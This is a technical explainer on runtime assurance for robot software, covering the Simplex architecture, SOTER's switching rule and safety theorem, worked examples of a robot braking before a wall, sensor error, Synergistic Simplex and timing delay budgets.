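# Runtime assurance frameworks for robot software

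## Why robot software needs monitors and fallback controllers

Runtime assurance (RTA) keeps a system safe during operation by monitoring an unverified component and overriding it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots. An RTA framework packages the monitor, the fallback controller and the switching logic as reusable software. SOTER, from researchers at the University of California at Berkeley, SRI International and Microsoft, is a programming language and runtime system built for that purpose. Other tools add similar components to robots that run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), the de facto standard platform for robot software.

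### A drone's software, from mission to motors

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses a drone that patrols a city as its running example. The drone's software has a layered layout common to many robots. At the top, the application picks the next place to visit. The motion planner then computes a chain of waypoints leading there, and the lines between the waypoints form a reference trajectory. Below the planner, low-level routines called motion primitives turn the next waypoint into control commands meant to keep the drone close to this trajectory. At the bottom, the autopilot runs the sensor drivers, estimates the drone's position and drives the motors. The layers can run on different computers. For example, the documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot, describes a setup in which the flight software runs on a dedicated flight controller and vision features run on a separate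 companion computer.

In this stack, the rule "never hit an obstacle" becomes two requirements. The planner must produce a path that misses every obstacle, and the motion primitives must keep the drone close enough to that path. Even if the path is safe, the drone can hit an obstacle by swinging wide on a corner. The patrol drone must also land before its battery runs out, wherever the mission has taken it.

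Most of the sophisticated parts of a robot's software come without proof that they work correctly. Planners often call a third-party library, and the motion primitives may come from a vendor or from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Learned control has since moved into the autopilot itself. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a single neural network that replaces PX4's whole chain of controllers and commands the motors directly. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page now lists two such modules, both marked experimental. One of them, RAPTOR, flies many different quadrotors without retuning, but users run it at their own risk, according to PX4's *RAPTOR* page.

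Conventional controllers have trouble too. Desai and colleagues flew a drone around four waypoints using the low-level controllers that PX4 supplies. Those controllers optimise for time, and in fast manoeuvres the drone overshot and its path ran into obstacles. The team also had a learned controller fly a figure of eight, which it followed closely on some runs and strayed from dangerously on others. Both controllers were usable for most of the mission, which is the practical reason to guard them instead of discarding them.

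More testing would catch some of these faults, but it cannot rule out the rest. The parts of the stack run concurrently and react to events, so the order of events changes from one run to the next, and a bug may appear only in one particular order. Very rare failures would also take too long to measure. Hobbs and colleagues write that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" when it happens about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand drones would have to fly day and night for some 114 years to log that many hours, and retraining a network would restart the count. Good scores for one component also do not carry over to the robot as a whole. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that information changes form at every step from sensor to action, and that assumptions get lost on the way.

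### ROS and its message channels

Despite its name, ROS runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. It lets a robot's programs exchange data and provides ready-made algorithms and developer tools. A ROS application consists of processes called nodes, each of which does one job. In the patrol drone, for example, every 10 milliseconds a node called MotionPrimitive reads the drone's position and the next waypoint, computes a command and sends it.

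*Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways for nodes to communicate. The most common is the topic, a named channel that any node can publish or subscribe to. A service is a request with a reply, useful when the sender needs to know that something got done. An action suits long tasks such as driving across a building. The client sets a goal, receives feedback along the way and can cancel.

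A publisher's code doesn't depend on which nodes subscribe to its topic, so a developer can add a monitor by subscribing a new node to the position topic without changing anything else. Stopping a bad command is harder because the message goes straight to every subscriber, so tools for ROS have to intercept it on the way. ROS enforces a message's type but doesn't check whether a correctly typed command would fly the drone into a wall.

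ROS 2 is a complete redesign of ROS 1, which began as a research platform and was popularised by the robotics incubator Willow Garage. ROS 1 relied on a central name server, so one crash could bring down the whole system. It also had no built-in security and struggled to deliver data over poor wireless links. In ROS 2, the nodes find each other directly and communicate through the Data Distribution Service, an open standard that military and space systems also use. ROS 2 adds authentication, encryption and access control. It also lets programmers enforce real-time limits, but it does not make timing predictable by default. Macenski and colleagues concede that asynchronous messages can make deterministic execution harder, which matters for a fallback controller that has to run on time.

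Support for the last ROS 1 release ended on 31 May 2025, according to Open Robotics' *ROS Noetic End-of-Life*. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* announced ROS 2's twelfth release in May 2026, with support until 2031. ROS 2 accounted for 91.2% of package downloads by October 2025, but Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* still counted about 11.6 million downloads of ROS 1 packages that month. These unmaintained packages add to the robot software that nobody is going to verify.

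### The Simplex architecture

Nearly every framework for runtime assurance descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The advanced controller (AC) performs well but has no safety guarantee. The safe controller (SC) is slower or clumsier, but engineers have verified that it keeps the robot safe. The decision module (DM), also verified, checks the robot's state at regular intervals and selects which controller's output to use. It uses the AC until it finds that the robot could break its safety rule before the DM can act again, and then switches to the SC.

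*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs in isolation, where it can reorder the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. If it finishes before a timer expires and a single pass over its output confirms that the list is in order, the system uses that list. Otherwise, the slow program does the sorting. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does. Robots need a different check, because there may be no quick test of whether a motor command is correct, and nobody can take a command back once the motors have obeyed it. The DM therefore tests the state to which the command would lead, and rejects the command if the SC might be unable to recover from there.

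### Safe sets and reachable sets

That test depends on the robot's state and its safe set. The state is everything about the robot that matters at one instant, such as position, speed and battery charge, and the safe set is the collection of states that satisfy the safety specification. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but to stop in time it would need to brake at around 170 times the force of gravity. A specification that only prohibits contact with the wall would still count this state as safe.

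Hobbs and colleagues therefore call the set of all states without contact the constraint set, and reserve "safe set" for the smaller set of states from which the car can avoid contact indefinitely. A car at distance *d* from the wall with maximum braking rate *a* is in the safe set if its speed is at most √(2*ad*). SOTER uses a single safe set, and its formal conditions on the SC rule out any specification that includes states where contact is unavoidable, like the one above.

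The boundary also depends on which fallback the engineers chose, because a weaker fallback shrinks the region in which the better controller may operate. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

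The reachable set is the collection of all states a system can reach within a given time, such as every position and speed a robot might have a moment from now. The set is smaller when the SC is in charge than when any controller might be, because engineers know how the SC behaves.

A monitor that treats the AC as a black box has to step in early, because it must allow for the worst command the AC could issue. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3. If it brakes now, it stops in 25 metres. If the AC stays in control for another half-second, in the worst case it accelerates as hard as it can. The car then travels about 10 metres, reaches 21.5 metres per second and needs another 29 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore step in 39 metres from the wall, which is 14 metres more than the car needs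 if it brakes immediately. In return, nobody has to analyse the AC's code, however large it is, as long as engineers know the full range of commands it can issue. They also need an accurate model of the car, since a wet road makes all of these figures wrong.

### Proving, reporting and intervening

Engineers ordinarily verify a program before it is used. They examine the program, or a mathematical model of it, and try to prove that every possible run meets the requirement. A robot does not need a monitor if this works for the whole system, but it often does not work for learned components. Zheng and colleagues report that formal verification of large foundation models still has severe scaling problems, and that correct behaviour for an open-ended component is itself difficult to specify.

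Runtime verification checks the running system against a formal property. By itself, it reports violations but does not necessarily prevent them. Runtime assurance can change the command, and Hobbs and colleagues treat this ability as its defining feature.

In an incident over Arizona in May 2016, an F-16 had both kinds of safeguard, a warning and an automatic recovery system. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", while the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft. The warnings were accurate but had no effect, because the only person who could act on them was unconscious. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a runtime assurance system that had been on these jets for less than two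 years, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was a human, but the system would have worked the same way with a neural network flying the jet.

Runtime assurance still requires proof before use, but moves it to the SC and the DM. Engineers can keep both small, and they do not have to repeat the proof when somebody retrains or replaces the AC. Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as extra confidence on top of a reasonably trustworthy controller, and would not use it to excuse a bad one. In their more recent research agenda for robots with foundation models, Zheng and colleagues still put a Simplex layer underneath everything else at run time.

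### The gaps that SOTER's designers saw

Desai and colleagues adopted Simplex, which had already been used in avionics and robotics, but criticized earlier uses of it on three points.

Most earlier projects either guarded a single untrusted component or wrapped the entire system in one instance of Simplex. Wrapping the patrol drone's entire system would require one SC that can replan a route, hold a trajectory and land on a low battery, plus one DM that covers all three tasks together. Desai and colleagues consider such a design difficult or infeasible to verify. They acknowledge exceptions among the earlier projects, including a study of runtime assurance at several levels of an unmanned aircraft's software and a component-based version of Simplex.

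The second complaint was that even those exceptions were design methods, which programmers had to turn into code without help from a programming language. On a robot, each of the three boxes in a Simplex diagram is a process with its own period, and messages wait in buffers between them. A proof that the SC takes over in time does not apply if the program breaks the timing that the proof assumed. In SOTER, the programmer declares the controllers, the timing and the safety tests, and a compiler generates the DM.

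The last complaint was that most earlier designs specified only the switch from AC to SC, not the return, so a robot could spend the rest of its mission in its slow mode after one alarm. Some systems did return control. The F-16's system does so once the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and other designs wait for a human or a reset. The simplest policy is to return control the moment the alarm clears, but then the robot may switch back and forth between controllers at the boundary, which makes its motion jerky and wears its actuators. Desai and colleagues wanted a rule for the return that came with a proof. Under their rule, control returns only when the robot is in a "safer set" inside the safe set, far enough from its edge that the AC, whatever it does, cannot take the robot out of the safe set before the DM can act again.

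## The runtime assurance module and its safety guarantee

SOTER's RTA module is a unit of software that combines this rule for returning control with the rule for taking it away. Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets five conditions, and they prove that a well-formed module never leaves its safe set, whatever its AC does. The proof takes less than a page, but meeting the conditions on a real robot is harder. Taken literally, the definitions of two of the safe sets in SOTER's own drone study violate one of the conditions.

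### What a module contains

Formally, a module is a tuple (N_ac, N_sc, N_dm, Δ, φ_safe, φ_safer). N_ac, N_sc and N_dm are the nodes that run the AC, the SC and the DM. Δ is the decision period, the time between two runs of the DM. φ_safe is the safe set, and φ_safer is the safer set inside it.

In the source code for the patrol drone, the programmer declares a module called SafeMotionPrimitive. The declaration names the ordinary node MotionPrimitive as the AC and MotionPrimitiveSC as the SC. It also names two Boolean functions. PhiSafer_MPr returns true when the drone is in the safer set. TTF2D_MPr, where TTF stands for "time to failure", returns true when the drone could leave the safe set within 2Δ. The SOTER compiler generates the DM from this declaration. The running program uses these two functions instead of checking φ_safe directly, so the safety guarantee depends on both being correct.

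The DM stores a single variable, the mode, which is either AC or SC. Every module starts in SC mode. The DM subscribes to every topic that either controller reads. It publishes no messages, but sets a flag that enables one controller's output and disables the other's. Both controllers keep running, but only messages from the enabled one reach the output topics. A command stays in force until the enabled controller publishes a new one, so the AC's last command remains in effect briefly after a switch to SC.

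### The switching rule in front of a wall

Each time the DM runs, it reads the current state *s* and applies this rule:

- If the mode is SC and *s* is in φ_safer, change the mode to AC.
- If the mode is AC and Reach(*s*, any, 2Δ) is not contained in φ_safe, change the mode to SC.
- Otherwise, leave the mode alone.

Reach(*s*, any, *t*) is the set of states the system can reach from *s* within time *t* under any controller. Desai and colleagues write an asterisk instead of "any".

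For example, a robot might be driving straight at a wall at 2 m/s. Its AC can accelerate at up to *a* = 2 m/s², and its SC can brake at *b* = 4 m/s². The state consists of the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v*. The robot needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop from speed *v*, which is half a metre at 2 m/s, so the safe set contains the states with *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*).

The DM has to switch much earlier than that, because it must allow for an AC that accelerates as hard as it can for the whole of 2Δ. With Δ = 0.15 s, that is 0.3 seconds:

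| Δ | Distance covered in 2Δ | Speed after 2Δ | Braking distance from that speed | Distance at which the DM must switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 s | 0.690 m | 2.60 m/s | 0.845 m | 1.535 m |
| 0.015 s | 0.061 m | 2.06 m/s | 0.530 m | 0.591 m |

The general formula for the switching distance is *v*²/2*b* + (1 + *a*/*b*)*x*, where *x* = 2Δ*v* + 2*a*Δ² is the distance that the AC can cover in 2Δ. Each metre in *x* adds more than a metre to the switching distance (1.5 metres in this example), because the AC also gains speed over that metre and the SC has to remove it. With the slow DM, two thirds of the 1.535 metres come from the wait and only a third from braking from the current speed. A DM that runs ten times as often shortens the switching distance by almost a metre, which gives the AC that much more floor to use.

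Some designs use a rougher margin that is easier to compute. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique of taking the region from which the fallback can recover and shrinking it by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step. In the wall example, the gap between the distance left and the distance needed can close at up to 3.9 m/s over the same 0.3 seconds, so the robot would have to switch at 1.67 metres.

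### The five conditions

In the table below, δ is the period of a node and O is the set of topics on which it publishes.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1a | δ(N_dm) = Δ, δ(N_ac) ≤ Δ, δ(N_sc) ≤ Δ | The DM runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least that often. |
| P1b | O(N_ac) = O(N_sc) | Both controllers publish on the same topics. |
| P2a | Reach(φ_safe, N_sc, ∞) ⊆ φ_safe | From any safe state, the SC keeps the robot safe forever. |
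| P2b | For every *s* in φ_safe there is a time *T* such that, for all *s*′ in Reach(*s*, N_sc, *T*), Reach(*s*′, N_sc, Δ) ⊆ φ_safer | From any safe state, the SC eventually brings the robot into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ. |
| P3 | Reach(φ_safer, any, 2Δ) ⊆ φ_safe | From the safer set, no controller can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. |

None of the five requires a proof about the AC's code. P1a and P1b only constrain how often it runs and where it publishes.

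The formula for P2b makes sense if *s*′ ranges only over the states at time *T*, which is how the paper explains it in words. But Desai and colleagues define Reach to include every state along the way, including the starting state. Taken literally, P2b would then require every safe state to be in the safer set already. By P3, no controller could ever leave the safe set, and the SC would be unnecessary.

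The simplest SC for the wall example is an emergency stop that brakes at full force and then holds still. It meets P2a because slowing from speed *v* to speed *v*′ takes (*v*² − *v*′²)/2*b* metres, which reduces the distance left to the wall and the distance needed to stop by the same amount. A robot that has enough room when it starts to brake therefore has enough room until it stops.

An SC that only brakes does not meet P2b. To satisfy P3, the safer set can only include states at least the switching distance from the wall. For a stationary robot with Δ = 0.15 s, that distance is 0.135 metres, because in 0.3 seconds the AC could drive the robot 0.09 metres and bring it to 0.6 m/s, and the robot would then need another 0.045 metres to stop. A robot standing 0.1 metres from the wall is safe but outside the safer set, and an SC that only brakes will never move it into that set.

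Even a slow approach can strand the robot there. Suppose the robot is 0.14 metres from the wall in AC mode. The DM's test passes, and the AC accelerates. At the next run of the DM, the robot is 0.118 metres from the wall and moving at 0.3 m/s, so the DM switches to the SC. Even if the SC brakes at once, the robot stops 0.106 metres from the wall and stays in SC mode permanently. An SC that brakes and then backs away until the robot is well over 0.135 metres from the wall meets both conditions, provided there is room behind the robot.

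Desai and colleagues say that P2b guarantees the return to the AC and that P3 keeps the system from switching straight back to the SC. However, P3 guarantees the AC only one decision period of control. If the SC backs the robot away until it is 0.2 metres from the wall and the AC then drives at the wall again, the AC keeps control for 0.15 seconds. If the programmer defines the safer set so that a stationary robot must be a metre from the wall, the same AC keeps control for 0.6 seconds.

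A smaller safer set means fewer switches but more time under the slower controller. Desai and colleagues leave the size of the set to the programmer. For their drone, they picked the largest safer set that P3 allows, which leaves no gap between the boundary for taking control and the boundary for giving it back.

Another way to handle the return is to set a dwell time, a minimum period that the fallback must stay in charge so that the robot has settled before the other controller returns. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this method, which suits a fallback that pulls the robot back to a path. A timer alone would work poorly for the emergency stop, because waiting does not move the robot away from the wall.

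### The theorem and its proof

SOTER's safety guarantee is Theorem 3.1. It concerns an invariant, meaning a property that stays true once it is true. The invariant for a module holds if either of these statements does:

- The mode is SC, and *s* is in φ_safe.
- The mode is AC, and Reach(*s*, any, Δ) ⊆ φ_safe.

In both cases the robot is in the safe set. In AC mode the invariant also requires that no command can take the robot out of the safe set within the next Δ. The theorem states that if a well-formed module starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, every state it can reach also satisfies it. Because modules start in SC mode, the robot only has to start in φ_safe.

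The proof takes a time *T* at which the DM runs and considers the four things that can happen.

- The mode is SC and stays SC. By P2a, the robot remains in the safe set.
- The mode changes from SC to AC. The robot must be in the safer set, so by P3 nothing the AC does can take it out of the safe set before *T* + 2Δ. By P1a, the DM runs again by *T* + Δ. At every moment until then, at least Δ of this protected time remains, which is what the invariant requires in AC mode.
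- The mode is AC and stays AC. The DM has just established that no controller can leave the safe set within 2Δ, so the same argument applies.
- The mode changes from AC to SC. The DM has found that the robot could leave the safe set within 2Δ. But the invariant held just before *T*, so the robot cannot leave within Δ. By P1a, the SC runs at least once in that time, and P2a protects the robot from then on.

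The last case explains why the DM looks 2Δ ahead even though it runs every Δ. One Δ covers the wait until the DM runs again. The other covers the wait until the SC runs, because the DM and SC may run at different times and the AC's last command stays in effect in between.

A look-ahead of only Δ can end in a collision. At 2 m/s, it would let the AC continue until the robot is 0.984 metres from the wall. If the DM runs at 0.99 metres, it leaves the AC in charge. After 0.15 seconds of full acceleration, the robot is 0.668 metres from the wall at 2.3 m/s. It needs 0.661 metres to stop, so it is still safe. The DM now switches, but the SC might not run until 0.15 seconds later. By then, the robot has 0.3 metres left and needs 0.845 to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.1 m/s. With a look-ahead of 2Δ, the same sequence starts at 1.54 metres and ends with the robot at rest five millimetres from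 the wall.

The proof does not use P2b. A module with the bare emergency stop is therefore safe, even though it may strand the robot. Three of the four cases depend on P1a, and the theorem no longer applies if the computer runs the SC late.

Desai and colleagues wrote their proof by hand. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA's Langley Research Center, later formalised the Simplex architecture in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. Their framework allows black-box components such as learned controllers, and a system built as an instance of the framework inherits its safety properties.

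### Safe sets that the safe controller cannot keep

P1a and P1b concern periods and topic names, which anyone can check by reading the program. P2a, P2b and P3 are claims about physics. Desai and colleagues treat how to check them as outside the scope of their paper. For the drone, they used two existing tools, FaSTrack to design the SC and the Level-Set Toolbox to compute the switching boundaries.

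P2a is the easiest of these to violate by accident because it applies to every state in the safe set, including the worst ones. For the drone's motion primitives, Desai and colleagues describe φ_safe as the region that no obstacle occupies. This region fails P2a once the drone is moving. A drone flying at a wall ten centimetres away is in free space, but no SC can keep it there. Free space is only a constraint set in Hobbs and colleagues' terms.

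The theorem is still true in such a case, but it no longer guarantees anything about the robot. Suppose the programmer of the wall robot defines φ_safe as "not touching the wall". The DM would then check only whether the AC could drive the robot into the wall within 0.3 seconds, and at 2 m/s it would let the robot get as close as 0.69 metres. If the DM runs when the robot is 0.7 metres away, it leaves the AC in control. At the DM's next run, the robot is 0.378 metres away and moving at 2.3 m/s, and it hits the wall at 1.5 m/s even if the SC brakes immediately.

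The remedy is to define φ_safe by what the SC can achieve, as *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b* does for the wall. The AC's room to operate then depends on how much of the SC's ability the engineers can prove. If they can prove braking of only 2 m/s² for a robot that actually brakes at 4 m/s², the DM has to switch at 2.38 metres instead of 1.535.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this loss. It gives the DM several fallback controllers to choose from. While the robot is running, it constructs the region that a fallback can safely handle in the current situation. In tests that ended on a physical robot, the DM took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

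### The battery module

The patrol drone's battery module has the same flaw in its definition, but its switching test is sound. The AC passes the current motion plan to the motion primitives. The SC is a verified planner that lands the drone from wherever it is. Desai and colleagues define the safe set as a charge above zero and the safer set as a charge above 85%.

Defining the safe set as any charge above zero does not satisfy P2a for a drone in the air. With 1% left at a height of fifty metres, the drone is in the safe set but may run out of charge while the SC is landing it. If the DM followed the definition strictly, it would switch to the SC only when the charge could reach zero within 2Δ, and the drone would fall.

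The DM in the drone's software uses a different test. It switches to the SC when the current charge minus *cost** is less than *T*_max. Here, *cost** is the most charge that any command could use in 2Δ, and *T*_max is the charge needed to land from the greatest height that the drone attains, a conservative figure that the engineers can compute before the flight. If landing takes at most 12% and the worst command uses 1% in 2Δ, the drone starts to land when its charge drops below 13%.

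In effect, this test protects a better safe set, the states in which the drone has more charge than it needs to land from its current height. That set does satisfy P2a, provided the landing uses no more charge than planned. As the drone descends, its charge falls, but so does the charge it still needs, just as the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink together. Because the DM waits no longer than *T*_max + *cost** allows, the drone is still in this set when the SC takes over. P3 also holds, since 85% is far more than the 13% at which the DM would act.

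P2b, however, holds only if recharging counts as part of the system. Landing does not charge the battery, so the drone gets back above 85% only if somebody plugs it in or it lands on a charger. Desai and colleagues call the module well-formed, which is true only under this assumption, but the safety guarantee does not depend on it.

The battery module's safety guarantee depends on *cost** being a real maximum. The formula takes the worst case over all commands, but not over headwinds or ageing cells, and the drone study assumes no wind. Because a battery drains slowly compared with a drone's motion, the battery module can use a larger Δ than the module for the motion primitives.

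### What the advanced controller might output

The theorem treats the AC as a black box, but Reach(*s*, any, 2Δ) is a worst case over an assumed set of commands, and the guarantee no longer holds if the AC issues a command outside that set. If the wall robot's AC can accelerate at 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 2, the DM still lets it continue at 1.54 metres from the wall, as before. If the SC then runs as late as P1a permits, it takes over with 0.805 metres left but needs 1.05 metres to stop, and the robot hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

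A clamp between the AC and the motors can enforce the limit. In what Hobbs and colleagues call hard clamping, the clamp passes commands inside the permitted range unchanged and replaces any other command with the nearest permitted one. A smooth version bends the commands gradually towards the limit. The clamp itself must then also be correct. It limits only the command, not the resulting motion. On a downhill slope of one in ten, for example, gravity adds about 1 m/s² to the robot's acceleration and reduces its braking deceleration by the same amount.

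The worst-case assumption can also take control from an AC that is behaving well, such as one that was about to brake by itself at 1.5 metres. Desai and colleagues note that computing the reachable set from the actual AC's behaviour would be more precise, but this would require analysing the AC.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) avoids both the worst case and the analysis by checking proposed commands at run time. Its DM always holds a command sequence known to be permanently safe, for example "brake to a standstill and stay there". It accepts a new sequence only if it is also permanently safe from the current state. Otherwise, the robot continues with the old sequence. The safety theorem therefore assumes a correct DM and a safe sequence at the start, but requires no proof about either controller.

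For the wall robot, this could nearly halve the distance. If the AC's next command is to hold the speed at 2 m/s for 0.15 seconds, the robot travels 0.3 metres and can then brake within 0.5 metres. The DM could accept this command at 0.8 metres from the wall, compared with SOTER's 1.535 metres, if the stored brake command takes effect as soon as the 0.15 seconds end. But the DM has to check a whole sequence of commands in the time available between two steps. SOTER moves most of that work to the design stage, where it becomes P2a.

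### Trusting the state estimate

All of these tests start from *s*, which a robot can only estimate. Desai and colleagues assume that the programs that estimate the drone's state are trustworthy and accurate within bounds. In their case study, the obstacles also stand still, and the drone has a complete map of them in advance.

The DM can handle bounded sensor errors by assuming the worst case. Suppose the wall robot's distance reading may be off by 0.1 metres and its speed reading by 0.1 m/s. The DM must then treat a reading of 2 m/s as 2.1 m/s and subtract 0.1 metres from the measured distance. With Δ = 0.15 s, it switches at a reading of 1.73 metres, about 0.2 metres earlier than with perfect sensors. The SC uses the same estimates, so P2a must hold for the SC and the estimator together.

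Recent work studies this problem for safety filters, which adjust a command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) designs a backup controller that uses only an estimate of the state to keep the system inside a fixed set of safe states. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that extending the usual guarantee for such filters to partly observed systems requires versions that are robust to measurement error, and proves a bound on what any such version can achieve.

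A broken sensor has no error bound. Hobbs and colleagues list simple checks for detecting one, such as watching for components that have stopped sending signals and rejecting values outside a reasonable range. The F-16's ground-collision system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot is then responsible for avoiding the ground. A robot with an unverified AC has no pilot to take over, so its designers need another way to handle bad data.

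Missed obstacles are harder still, because every reading may look reasonable. If a neural network fails to see a parked car, a DM that relies on the network has no reason to intervene. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) tackles this problem for self-driving cars.

The runtime assurance module builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. In that design, a learned system drives the car, and a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a classical algorithm that works on the geometry of LiDAR data (distance measurements made with laser pulses). This algorithm provably detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the sensor and the algorithm. More distant obstacles therefore have to be taller for detection to be guaranteed. This limit determines the maximum speed at which the car can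 always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brakes the car to a full stop.

Perception Simplex brakes too often because it treats everything in view as being in the car's path. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the learned system and the safety layer. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first reports which constraint the action violates and requests another proposal. If the second proposal also fails the check, the safety layer acts. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe, assuming that the check never passes an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available. The second assumption plays the same role as P2a.

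Passing information the other way, from the network to the safety layer, needs more care, and designers usually forbid it. Bansal and colleagues model the car's software as a graph along which faults can spread, and ask which of the network's outputs the safety layer may use. It must not use anything that the network's obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then disable both detectors. They also exclude anything computed from the obstacle detection, because that would create a loop, which their model does not cover. That leaves functions with no path to or from the obstacle detection, and they choose lane detection. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest.

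Synergistic Simplex still guarantees that a fault in obstacle detection alone cannot cause a collision. If lane detection also fails, the car is less safe than under Perception Simplex. For example, if a fault passes along each link with probability one half and both functions are faulty, the fault reaches the driving commands in 50% of cases under Perception Simplex, 62.5% under Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer.

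Bansal and colleagues argue that neither design guarantees safety in this situation, and that a car that cannot find its lane is in danger regardless. This argument is fair for drifting out of the lane but weaker for a stationary car ahead, because Perception Simplex would still have braked for it. Their definition of independence also permits two functions to share the same sensor data, so one confusing scene could mislead both. In their own tests, a single network produces both outputs.

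The tests used the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs per setting and a learned driver deliberately made blind to the obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned driver alone collided every time, and both safety designs stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, there were no collisions, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only one of ten runs, while Synergistic Simplex completed it in seven. These runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected driver, which exceeded the provably safe speed.

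The learned driver in CARLA could not accept constraints, so the team tested the second-chance mechanism separately in the nuPlan simulator. The car steered around the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. All obstacles stood still, as the proof requires. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee also covers vehicles driving away from the car, as on a divided highway, but leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

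## How quickly the switch must happen

Under SOTER's theorem, the SC must take over within 2Δ of the last test that left the AC in charge. In the patrol drone's code, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the limit is 300 milliseconds. The proof does not guarantee that a real computer will meet this limit. When Desai and colleagues ran the drone's software in simulation for 104 hours, the SC ran too late 34 times, and the drone crashed each time.

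The timing guarantee for the switch holds if the response time is no longer than the horizon. The horizon is how far into the future the DM's test covers, which is 2Δ in SOTER. The response time is the longest possible delay between the sensor measurement used in a passed test and the moment the SC's command acts on the motors. Engineers can choose the horizon, but a longer one reduces the floor space the robot can use, as in the example of the robot in front of the wall. They have to calculate the response time by adding up the maximum delay of each of its parts, and they have to justify each maximum.

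### The delay budget

| Delay | What happens | SOTER's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age of the sensor data | The DM tests a state that the sensors measured a while ago. | Zero |
| Wait for the next decision | Danger arises just after the DM has run. | Up to Δ |
| Computation | The DM evaluates its test, and the SC works out a command. | Zero |
| Message delivery | Data travels between processes or computers. | Zero |
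| Wait for the SC's turn | The SC has just run when the DM enables it. | Up to Δ |
| Late start | The SC is due, but the processor is busy with something else. | Zero |
| Actuation | Motors and brakes take time to respond. | Counted only if the engineers' model of the robot includes it |

The zeros follow from the way SOTER models time. Each node has a calendar, which lists the exact times at which it takes a step. The nodes due at the current time take their steps one after another while the model's clock stands still, and then the clock jumps to the next entry in any node's calendar. A step includes reading the inputs, computing and publishing, so all of this takes no time in the model, and every other node can read the result in the same instant. The clock cannot advance past a node that is due, so no node is ever late, and the model cannot represent what happened in the 34 crashes.

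The model does not specify the order in which nodes run when they are due at the same time, so the SC may take its step just before the DM enables the SC's output. The SC must then wait a full period for its next step, so the budget includes that wait.

The wall robot can crash if its DM treats a real delay as zero. At 2 m/s with Δ = 0.15 s, the DM lets the AC continue until the robot is 1.535 metres from the wall. If there is an uncounted delay of 100 milliseconds, the AC can accelerate for 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3, during which the robot covers 0.96 metres and reaches 2.8 m/s. It needs another 0.98 metres to stop, so the DM should have switched at 1.94 metres. In the worst case, the SC starts to brake with 0.575 metres left, and the robot hits the wall at 1.8 m/s.

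The 100 milliseconds have the same effect whether they come from an old LiDAR scan, a slow network or a busy processor. At this speed, every extra millisecond adds about 4 millimetres to the distance the robot needs.

Once engineers know about the delay, they can either extend the horizon to 400 milliseconds and give up the 40 centimetres, or run the DM and the SC every 100 milliseconds instead of every 150. With the shorter period, two waits plus the extra 100-millisecond delay again total 300 milliseconds, so 1.535 metres is enough, provided the DM's test looks 300 milliseconds ahead and not just 2Δ, which is now 200. The safer set needs the same horizon as the DM's test, since P3 protects the robot after control returns to the AC. With a 400-millisecond horizon, a stationary robot must be at least 0.24 metres from the wall before the AC can regain control, compared with 0.135 metres for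 a 300-millisecond horizon.

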